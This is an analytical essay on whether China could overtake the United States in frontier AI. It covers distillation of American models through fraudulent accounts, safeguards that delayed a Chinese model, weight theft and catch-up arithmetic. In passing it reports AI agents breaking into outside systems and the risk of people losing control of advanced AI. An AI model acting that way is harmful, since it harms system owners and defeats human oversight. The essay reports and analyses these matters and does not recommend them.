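A follower gains more from an open-weight model than from a paper, because it can start from a working model instead of an idea. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers had used American open models extensively, and that versions modified by outside developers often match or beat the originals on standard tests. But the best American models are closed, so followers can no longer reach the frontier this way.

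Some of the borrowing now goes the other way. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### How distillation works

In its original technical sense, distillation trains a "student" model to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to possible next words. Outsiders cannot do this with Claude or GPT, because the companies do not reveal those probabilities. In the looser sense that people use today, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* contrasts with the technical one, the student simply trains on the teacher's answers:

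1. The developer collects questions or tasks in an area it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. The teacher answers them. If it shows its reasoning, the developer keeps that as well.
3. The developer throws out wrong or poor answers, using software checks, people or another model.
4. The student trains on the remaining examples until it tends to produce similar answers.
5. The developer tests the student and chooses the next area to work on.

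In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this and other cases from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The model used as a teacher can also grade the answers of the model being trained, instead of writing answers for it to learn from.

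The method is common and legal in itself. American companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

Results from DeepSeek show how much a student can learn. The company used R1 to train several smaller Qwen models:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
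|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97% | 80% | 72% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94% | 73% | 62% |
| Student | 7 billion | 93% | 56% | 49% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 84% | 29% | 34% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher on MATH but was 22 points behind on science questions. Narrow skills are easier to copy than broad knowledge, so a distilled model can look better on a few well-known tests than it is in general.

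Distillation also cannot replace all of the follower's own training. The best models now need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, another model's attempts cannot replace the model's own, and generating attempts takes most of the compute. The follower therefore needs its own chips for this stage.

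### The accusations and the reply

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In September, a joint US government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's list. The agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and concluded that it had made development much faster and cheaper, but did not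 estimate how many months it saved.

Some details of the advisory do not support so strong a conclusion. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after the original R1, so it could have helped only with later versions.

They also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days. The data may have improved the last stage of Kimi K3's training, but it cannot explain most of what Kimi K3 can do.

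China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private talks in July, saying they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promising nothing specific.

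The ministry is right that the technique is standard, but the complaint is that Chinese companies broke the terms of service and used false accounts. Neither point shows how much the companies gained.

### How much of China's progress does it explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said distillation was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

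Data distilled from a leader's model could make up a large part of a rival's post-training, but it does little to replace pre-training. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. That is at most about 1% of the 40 trillion tokens Meta used for one model in 2025, but it is 7 to 20 times the size of the dataset of worked examples used in post-training Olmo 3, an American open model.

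The amount of data a rival collects from a stronger model is a poor guide to how much it gains, though. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the rival's model worse, and finding out what helps takes research. A small dataset can also be valuable. Interconnects expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, but if each ran to 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1's reasoning into other models.

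Epoch AI guesses, on weak evidence, that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. A threefold reduction would be equivalent to four to six months of progress at the rate American developers have recently improved their compute and algorithms. The best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind in 2026, so without distillation the gap might have been nearly twice as large. Interconnects, however, does not consider distillation crucial to Chinese post-training and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

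scaling01 found that the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, which might be when large-scale distillation began. But scaling01 does not trust this timing as evidence of when distillation began, because catching up is easier than breaking new ground, developers can train for well-known tests, and the comparison selects the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

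Distillation is probably a significant reason Chinese developers are close to the leader, but the evidence does not show that it is the main one.

### The delay of GLM-5.5

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, The Business Times reported. Moonshot reportedly switched to distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

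This is the most direct evidence so far that Chinese developers depend on American models, but it is only one case. The account of the cause comes from a single anonymous source, and AI companies often miss their deadlines. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, so its size alone could have caused problems.

The delay from the safeguards also seems short. Z.ai had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, about a month late. If the new American rule on rented chips pushes the release into 2027, most of the delay will come from a shortage of chips.

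Moonshot's switch suggests that safeguards at one or two companies have a limited effect while others sell models that are nearly as good. Developers can also distill open-weight models, which Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* are now strong enough to reduce the need for Claude or GPT. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that permanently losing access to American models to distill would set Chinese labs back temporarily. Independent companies such as Moonshot would be hurt most, because large technology companies have more data of their own.

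The case shows that safeguards can delay a Chinese developer. It does not show that Z.ai needed American help to build the model, or what would happen if Z.ai had no stronger model to learn from.

### Stolen weights and trade secrets

A company that stole a frontier model's weights would gain far more than one that distilled the model. It would have the model itself without paying to train it, and could train it further. Pilz and colleagues warn that states and competitors may try this. The September advisory, however, accuses Chinese companies of copying models' outputs, not of stealing weights.

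A rival that stole the leader's model would match the leader on the day of the theft. The stolen model would soon be out of date if the leader kept improving, but if the leader had stopped, the rival could start on the next advance at once instead of spending a year catching up. A Western stall would therefore make theft more valuable. The rival would still need chips to run the model and train its successor.

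Stolen trade secrets, such as the details of a training method, would save experiments but not the training run itself.

Closing one route helps less when others remain open. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route a rate, the average number of times a year it would succeed. If the routes are independent and the rates constant, then

expected wait = 1 / (sum of the rates)

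Commey uses an illustrative total of 0.95 for a capable adversary, which gives a wait of about 13 months. Suppose that 0.5 of this came from the follower's own research, 0.3 from distillation and 0.15 from theft:

| Routes open | Total rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 13 months |
| Research and distillation | 0.80 | 15 months |
| Research and theft | 0.65 | 18 months |
| Research only | 0.50 | 24 months |

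These rates are invented, but they show why even perfect security would only delay a capable follower. The calculation also applies only to capabilities that somebody already has, since nobody can distil or steal a model that does not exist.

### If the leader stopped

If American progress stopped, a Chinese developer could keep copying for roughly a year until it caught up. It would then have no stronger model to learn from, and no competitor's successes to help it judge which ideas were worth trying.

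The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University similarly warned that relying too much on distillation, their own method, could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

The history of the field partly supports this fear. OpenAI and Google, two of the companies with the most compute, produced the modern language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models. Epoch AI expects such companies to keep finding more of the important ideas, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute and they can pay the best researchers more.

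But a student model can sometimes pass its teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time better than the larger Opus, which Interconnects attributes largely to Anthropic having trained it well on Opus's outputs. In July, Kimi K3 beat every American model, including Fable 5, on a web design test. Good data, fast work and the student's own reinforcement learning can add to what the teacher provided, at least in some fields.

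DeepSeek has also produced original methods that other companies have adopted, such as multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in 2024. As a language model writes, it stores information about every earlier token, and in a long conversation this fills much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version instead. The company reported that V2, the first model to use the method, needed 93% less memory for this than its previous model. The saving is particularly useful in China, which is short of high-bandwidth memory.

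Another is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. The older method trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well each answer will score. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

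If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely, without needing a second network.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. At this stage the model learned from its own attempts rather than from a teacher model, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek did not achieve this entirely independently, because OpenAI had already shown with o1 that reasoning models work, and the US agencies allege that DeepSeek used the outputs of American models to train V3, the model R1-Zero was built from.

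These examples show that Chinese researchers can make important technical advances. But both methods made it cheaper to do things other companies could already do, and neither opened a new direction as important as reasoning models.

Still, the record is weak evidence of what Chinese developers would do without a leader to follow. Copying is sensible while it takes fewer resources than developing new methods, so they might copy even if they could do original work. If American progress stopped, they would have a stronger reason to take risks on new ideas. Their limited compute would remain a handicap, because they would have to run the failed experiments that American companies now run.

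How much Chinese developers could gain also depends on the kind of stall. If American companies ran out of money for training but kept selling their existing models, Chinese developers could catch up by training on those models' outputs. If the American government blocked new releases instead, Chinese developers would lose access to the newest models' outputs.

If a Chinese developer moved ahead and published its model's weights, as Moonshot and DeepSeek usually do, American companies could download the model and start learning from it the same day. They would have the follower's advantages and more chips. A Chinese lead would last only if the developer kept its best models closed or if whatever had stopped the Americans still prevented them from training new models.

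## How long would a slowdown have to last for the lead to change hands?

If every American developer stopped improving its models today, a Chinese developer improving at its recent pace would take the lead in roughly ten months. It would need about 15 months if its progress slowed as it ran out of American advances to learn from. If American developers instead slowed to about half their usual pace, the slowdown would have to last about two years, and even that might not be enough. These estimates come from simple formulas with illustrative inputs, and nobody has measured the most important input, which is how fast Chinese developers would improve on their own.

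### Two developers at steady speeds

Let D be the follower's distance behind the leader in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The follower gains f points a year and the slowed leader gains s. The gap shrinks by f − s points a year, so the lead passes after

time = D / (f − s)

If s is as large as f, the lead never passes.

In July 2026, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 5.5 points below Anthropic's Mythos Preview and estimated that Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, if American progress had stopped completely, Moonshot would have caught up in 5.5 / 13.8 = 0.4 years, or 4.8 months. If American progress had instead slowed to 7.5 points a year, close to the frontier's pace before the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, the gap would have shrunk by 6.3 points a year and Moonshot would have caught up in 10.5 months.

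Both sides have released better models since then. A commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives Kimi K3.1 Pro an ECI score of 162. Fable 5.2 scored 174, so the gap is now 12 points. The table keeps f at 13.8 throughout:

| Models compared | D | Complete stop | Leader slowed to 7.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview, July estimates | 5.5 | 4.8 months | 10.5 months |
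| Kimi K3 and Fable 5, September data | 5.2 | 4.5 months | 9.9 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2, November data | 12 | 10.4 months | 22.9 months |

The time needed for the lead to change hands more than doubled between September and November, although Chinese progress did not slow. American models first passed a score of 162 on 23 April and reached 174 on 9 November, a rate of about 22 points a year. A follower gaining 13.8 points a year would need over ten months to gain the 12 points that the leader gained in six and a half.

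All these scores are uncertain. In its September data, Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3. If the two errors are independent, the gap of about five points could be off by four points in either direction. With the same error, the November gap could be from 8 to 16 points.

The follower's speed is uncertain too. The best Chinese score rose from 139.7 for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to 162 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, or 12.7 points a year. It rose faster between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about 17 points a year, but that rate comes from two models released three months apart. Combining the extremes gives a catch-up time of 6 to 15 months if the leader stops completely, and 10 months to three years if it slows to 7.5 points a year.

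The historical record gives a similar range for a complete stop in Western progress. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. A follower moving as fast as the leader had would need that long to catch up.

The same formula can show how long each kind of Western slowdown would have to last. If the Americans normally gain 14 points a year and a slowdown costs them m months of progress a year, then s = 14 × (1 − m/12). Taking the middle of the estimates given earlier for each cause:

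| Slowdown | Months lost per year | Leader's speed | Time until the lead passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory shortage | 3 | 10.5 | 3.6 years |
| Fall in investment, or a federal moratorium on data centres | 5.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 years |
| Loss of Taiwan's factories | 7 | 5.8 | 1.5 years |
| Complete stop | 12 | 0 | 10 months |

The table assumes that China keeps its present pace, which is unlikely if Taiwan's factories stop or markets crash worldwide. A memory shortage that ended after 2027 would be far too short for the lead to change hands. A slump in investment could shift the lead, but only if it lasted almost two years and hit all the leading American companies.

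### What happens when the leader starts again

A Chinese developer that passed the Americans would not necessarily be the first to build advanced AI, because the Americans could start again and retake the lead. Suppose advanced AI lies A points above the leader's present level. The leader stops for T years and then resumes at v points a year, so it arrives after T + A/v years. The follower has to cover both D and A, which takes (D + A)/f years. The follower therefore arrives first if

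T > (D + A)/f − A/v

If both move at the same speed, A cancels out and the stop again has to last D/f. If the Americans restart faster, the stop has to last longer. Suppose advanced AI is 20 points away and the Americans resume at 20 points a year. The stop would then have to last almost 16 months instead of ten. Nobody knows what ECI score would correspond to advanced AI, so the 20 points are only an example.

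American developers could plausibly progress quickly after a restart because they have more chips. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. If their models were equally good, this might make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, a Chinese developer that was three months ahead when the Americans restarted would lose its lead a little over three months later.

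This advantage would be smaller if the cause of the stall persisted. A company that had run out of money, for instance, might have sold its chips or let its contracts for them lapse.

### When the follower needs someone to follow

The calculations so far assume that Chinese developers would progress just as fast without American models ahead of them. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the present gap matters less than what it would become if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, built with China's own chips, researchers and data, and ones derived from the United States. The American sources include smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research.

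A simple way to include this dependence is to let the follower's speed be

speed = a + bG

where G is the remaining gap, a is the speed the follower could manage alone, and b is how much speed it gains from each point by which the leader is ahead. As the gap closes, there is less to copy and the follower slows towards a.

Suppose a is 6 points a year, the pace of the frontier before reasoning models. With the mid-2026 gap of 5.5 points, b has to be about 1.42 to give Moonshot's actual speed, since 6 + 1.42 × 5.5 ≈ 13.8. If the leader stops completely, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + bG, and solving that equation gives

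time = (1/b) ln(1 + bD/a)

which is 0.59 years, or about 7 months. At constant speed it was 4.8.

The November gap needs a new value of b. With b still at 1.42, a follower 12 points behind would gain 23 points a year, faster than the Chinese frontier has moved. Setting b to 0.65 restores the speed of 13.8 and gives 15.4 months. The result depends heavily on a:

| Speed alone (a, points a year) | Complete stop, gap of 5.5 | Complete stop, gap of 12 |
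|---|---|---|
| 13.8 (no dependence) | 4.8 months | 10.4 months |
| 10 | 5.6 months | 12.2 months |
| 6 | 7.0 months | 15.4 months |
| 3 | 9.3 months | 20.3 months |
| 1 | 13.5 months | 29.5 months |
| 0 | Never | Never |

A follower that could only copy would close half of the 12-point gap in about seven months, half of the rest in the next seven, and so on, so it would get very close to the leader but never pass it.

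Dependence makes an even bigger difference if the leader slows down without stopping. The gap then shrinks only until the follower is moving as slowly as the leader, which happens when

G = (s − a)/b

With s at 7.5, a at 6 and b at 0.65, the gap settles at 2.3 points and the follower never takes the lead. If the follower's speed stayed constant, the same slowdown would change the lead in 23 months. If a were 10, the follower would take the lead, but only after almost three years. In this model, a follower can overtake a slowed leader only if its speed on its own is higher than the leader's.

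We cannot work out a from past scores. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower stays about 12 points behind. This could happen whether the follower depends entirely on the leader or is almost independent, because a larger b can make up for a smaller a. These two kinds of follower would behave differently only if the leader slowed or the follower lost access to the leader's work. The delay of GLM-5.5 may be an early example of lost access, but its causes are unclear.

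Some American inputs would also keep their value after the lead had changed. A smuggled Nvidia chip works just as well for a developer in first place, so it contributes to a. Distillation stops helping once there is no stronger model to learn from, so it belongs in bG. Even without a leader to follow, a Chinese developer could therefore progress faster than its homegrown capabilities alone would allow, unless export controls also cut off the chips.

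tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may have a large effect and is relatively easy to limit. Suppose better safeguards halved b from 0.65 to 0.325, while a stayed at 6. The time needed after a complete stop would rise from 15.4 to 18.5 months. Three extra months would be useful, but most of the protection comes from the size of the gap and from how slowly the follower moves alone.

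### Computing power would take longer to equalise

A Chinese developer could have the best model while China still had far fewer chips. If the United States has R times as much computing power, American computing power grows by a factor of g each year and China's by a factor of h, the two are equal when R × gᵗ = hᵗ. Solving for t gives

years to parity = ln R / (ln h − ln g)

If the United States starts with an 11-fold lead (R = 11), and China grows threefold a year (h = 3) while the United States grows 2.5-fold (g = 2.5), China reaches parity in about 13 years. If American growth fell to 1.3-fold a year while China's stayed at threefold, parity would take just under three years.

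Eleven is on the high side for R. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. The writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), and Parrack uses nine. But the ratio matters less than the growth rates, as the results for R between 7 and 11 show:

| Growth in Chinese computing power | American growth 2.5-fold a year | American growth 1.3-fold a year |
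|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 11 to 13 years | 2.3 to 2.9 years |
| 2-fold a year | Never | 4.5 to 5.6 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | Never | 14 to 17 years |

The first row is very optimistic for China, since Huawei's 2026 production increases China's computing power by less than half. The last row is closer to what Chinese factories can now supply. In that case, the United States would still have more computing power than China until about 2040, even with a severe American slowdown.

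China does not need as much computing power as the United States to build the best model. RAND points out that American companies use only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models. China's shortage has less effect on its best model than on how widely it can use AI, how many research approaches it can try and how many strong companies it can support.

China could therefore easily lose a lead it gained during a short stall. It might keep the lead if the stall continued, or if being a few months ahead mattered far more than usual at that time.

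### When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems already write most of the code at leading laboratories. If they became good enough to speed up all of AI research, a lead of a few months could come to mean a much larger gap in capability.

Suppose AI makes research three times as fast once models reach a certain level, and the American leader gets there ten months before its Chinese rival. In those ten months the leader makes 30 months of ordinary progress, and the gap in capability triples from about 12 ECI points to about 35. When the Chinese developer reaches the same level, its research also becomes three times as fast, and it covers the 35 points in another ten months, so it is still ten months behind.

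The lead lasts longer if the follower speeds up less. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and so do their experiments. If a chip shortage limited the Chinese developer to a 1.6-fold increase in speed, it would need about 19 months to cover the 35 points.

The AI Futures Project modelled a much more extreme case, in which AI enlarges the pool of research talent a thousandfold and each AI is as good a researcher as the best humans. It estimates that progress would be 25 times as fast. A ten-month lead would then equal almost 21 years of progress at today's pace.

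The timing of a stall would matter greatly in such a world. If American developers stopped for a year just before reaching this level, a Chinese developer that kept its pace would reach it about a month and a half before the Americans restarted. The Chinese developer would then be the first to make years of progress in months, although with fewer chips.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that a thousand times as much talent would bring only 25 times the speed, which implies a severe bottleneck. Researchers still have to wait for experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. AI agents also remain poor at open-ended research.

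Leaks would also limit the advantage. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that most advances made in one country soon spread to the other or are stolen. The AI Futures Project thinks leaks explain why the large companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Parrack warns that American companies are not on course to protect their models and methods against theft by a foreign state. A lead in chips is safer than a lead in ideas because a data centre can't be copied the way a model or method can.

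The November scores are weak evidence that the leaders are already pulling away. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a score of about 168 for a new record-setting model in mid-November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range. A score that high would occur about one time in 20 even if the trend had not changed, and better training methods or larger models could also explain it. Several more scores above the line would be stronger evidence of acceleration, but would not show that AI had caused it.

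### Does a later date favour Asia?

According to a common argument, the later advanced AI arrives, the more likely it is to be built in Asia. Proponents expect building AI to become more like a large construction project, where resources matter more than new ideas. They add that American ideas would reach China within a year anyway, and that American institutions might weaken during the delay. Sceptics reply that large state-led projects are good at carrying out a plan but bad at trying unusual ideas, and that the United States has a better record of producing breakthroughs.

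The argument that a slowdown would give China the lead is strongest if the slowdown lasts into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project, which expects the United States to win an early race, agrees that China would be in a strong position if AI started to improve itself rapidly only in the 2030s. It expects China to make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if export controls remain leaky. Strict controls that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. Once China had these chips, it could also use its advantage in electricity.

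Before 2030, delay might help the United States. Huawei's output is shrinking relative to Nvidia's, and the November rule on rented chips has closed one of China's main routes to foreign computing power. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, predicted that the capability gap would widen as export controls took effect. The gap widened in November 2026, although one month's releases do not prove that the controls caused this. China's chances of taking the lead may therefore fall for a few years before they rise.

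The cause of the delay matters as much as its length. If advanced AI arrives late because larger models bring smaller gains for everyone, the gap narrows but the lead need not change hands. If it arrives late because American companies lost their funding, that same loss gives China a chance to take the lead. A treaty that held both countries back could delay advanced AI for a decade without changing who was ahead, as long as it also limited chip production.

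The argument is about China, since no other Asian country has a developer near the frontier. It is plausible for the 2030s but doubtful for the next three or four years. tilmanr and Schaeffer note that recent evidence suggests advanced AI will arrive earlier, which would favour the United States.

### Scenarios in which the West slows

In the scenario *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (2025), a trade war causes a depression, most AI companies fail and the United States loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. The American president then limits the share of chips that the leading company, "OpenBrain", may use for itself. China pools its chips and steals almost all the important American advances.

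By early 2027 China has an edge. Its best model is slightly better than its best human researcher, but thousands of copies think so alike that together they contribute only as much as about ten very fast colleagues. Research becomes three times as fast, then becomes very slow because neither country can get more chips. Nobody builds superhuman AI that decade.

The scenario is fiction, and neither the depression nor the invasion had happened by December 2026. It is still useful because the lead changes only after the Americans lose chips and money, their government restricts them, and their security fails. It also describes a follower that takes the lead without reaching advanced AI, because the same disaster that stopped the leader damaged the follower's chip supply.

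In *AI 2027*, an American company stays ahead, but its lead depends on security. The leading Chinese developer is about six months behind in mid-2026, and the gap falls to two months after China steals the weights of an American model. The six-month gap has proved accurate so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October with a score that American models had first passed exactly six months earlier.

Anthropic's policy paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has locked in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, China has won with the help of American computing power. Based on the November gap and Moonshot's recent speed, the American lead is about ten months, so it would have to grow to reach even the low end of the better outcome.

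The newest scenarios concern deliberate slowdowns. After several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called in September 2026 for "pacing", or developing frontier AI more slowly than its developers could. Parrack argues that the United States can slow down and still stay ahead because it leads by years in computing power, though only by months in models. American developers could use twice as much computing power for research as Chinese ones, still extend their lead, and devote the rest to safety, security and customers.

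Parrack also suggests that pacing might not delay progress at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. This is possible, but only if pacing prevents enough setbacks to make up for the time lost by moving more slowly.

Abu Baker makes the more modest claim that a one-month American pause would not risk the lead. The arithmetic supports this, since a Chinese developer gaining 13.8 points a year would close a little over one point of a 12-point gap in that month. Slowing to half speed for two years would be much riskier, because the outcome depends on how fast Chinese developers can progress on their own.

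### Forecasts of who will be first

Few forecasts directly predict who will build advanced AI first. Most cover leaderboard rankings, the size of a training run or the length of the gap.

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* tracks a prediction that "A Chinese lab overtakes the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard". Eligible leaderboards include LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and the Artificial Analysis index. The model has to rank first for broad ability and stay there through routine updates, so Kimi K3's win on a web design test does not count. When State of AI last updated the page, Chinese models had reached LMArena's top five but had not taken and held first place. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to first in October but has since fallen ten points behind.

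Even if the prediction came true, it would be weak evidence about advanced AI, because a developer can lead for a few weeks just because its rival hasn't released its next model yet. State of AI itself says that first place would not settle the competition, but would change how buyers and governments think about it.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asked how many months a Chinese developer would take to match a Western training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times the size of GPT-4's. The median forecast was 11.6 months, and half of the forecasts fell between 6.6 and 16.1. Only 14 people took part, and the question closed on 2 January 2025, before DeepSeek released R1. The forecasters were also predicting the size of training runs, and a developer can lag in size even when its smaller models perform well.

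Recent estimates of the gap come from individual writers. In November 2026, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Two weeks later, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and measures against distillation took effect. Both figures are close to the ten months calculated above, but neither is a forecast of which country will reach advanced AI first.

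Speakers at the Beijing conference in January 2026 gave a Chinese company a less than 20% chance of taking the lead within three to five years. That is still the closest thing to a direct forecast, though the speakers did not assume a Western stall.

scaling01's trend lines offer a test that will come much sooner. On the Artificial Analysis index, the July line for Moonshot passed Anthropic's in February 2027. To meet the February date, Moonshot would have to make up the ten points that now separate it from Fable 5.2 in under three months, and Anthropic would have to release nothing better in the meantime.

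## What would change if a rival built advanced AI first?

A rival that built advanced AI a few months before the West would be more likely to gain a limited advantage than to dominate the world. It would be the first to use new hacking, military and surveillance abilities, and would have more influence over how other countries use AI. To dominate, it would have to turn its lead into overwhelming power before others caught up, and there is little evidence that it could. People could lose control of advanced AI whichever country built it. The leading American companies take more visible precautions than Chinese ones, but they have weakened some of their safety promises, partly because of competition.

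### Is there a finish line?

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a large enough lead in technology and other resources to allow "complete world domination". If the first country to build advanced AI gained such an advantage, finishing a month behind it could be as bad as finishing ten years behind.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the American case for racing into four claims: that some possible AI system would make a superpower dominant, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could build the system soon, and that trying to build it is the best policy even if rivals react. Most debate is about the fourth claim and assumes the other three.

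Anthropic wants the United States to lead, but its May 2026 policy paper describes a continuing contest with no finish line. Countries compete over who has the best models, who adopts AI fastest at home, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and who stays politically stable as the economy changes. Anthropic considers the models most important, but thinks China could make up for slightly weaker ones by using them more widely.

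The continuous view fits what has happened so far. AI became very good at mathematics while it was still poor at open-ended research, so two countries could each claim to have built advanced AI first, depending on the test. But being first to a single ability can matter. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up in hacking about six months later, but the bugs stayed fixed. A hostile government with the same head start could have used such bugs to break into computers.

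### What could a lead of a few months achieve?

A short lead would become lasting dominance only if AI improved itself very quickly, the leader put the results to use, and rivals could not copy them.

Ten months of ordinary progress would probably not be enough. Ten months might be enough if AI sped up research as much as in the AI Futures Project's extreme case, but Mateusz objects that nobody knows what would start such a speedup or where it would stop.

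Anthropic expects governments to deploy some new military capabilities within weeks. That is plausible for hacking, which needs only computers, but weapons take longer because someone has to build them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

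Being much stronger may not be enough either. Mateusz points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get the governments it wanted. China also has nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI could not make a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power reliable. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks.

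Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers, it would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance for each, it would still miss at least one about 10% of the time. A flaw in the command system that disabled every launcher at once would be much more dangerous, and superhuman AI might be better at finding one.

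A lead in chips would last longer than a lead in models, because rivals could soon copy the leader's models by stealing them or using published weights. That favours the United States.

### What would the winner do next?

The writer Gwern Branwen asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what the United States would do if it built AGI a year before China. Once the United States revealed the system, China would know that AGI was possible and start its own crash programme. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Branwen doubts that any government would choose the drastic options. Asking the AI for a plan would not help if the government refused to carry out the only plans that would work.

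History gives this doubt some support. Mateusz notes that the United States did not protect its advantage by launching a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s or a first strike on Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Sabotage would be easier to order but hard to carry out. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, took several years to prepare, and China has far more technical staff than Iran to defend its laboratories. AI could find software flaws faster, but attackers would still need detailed intelligence about each target.

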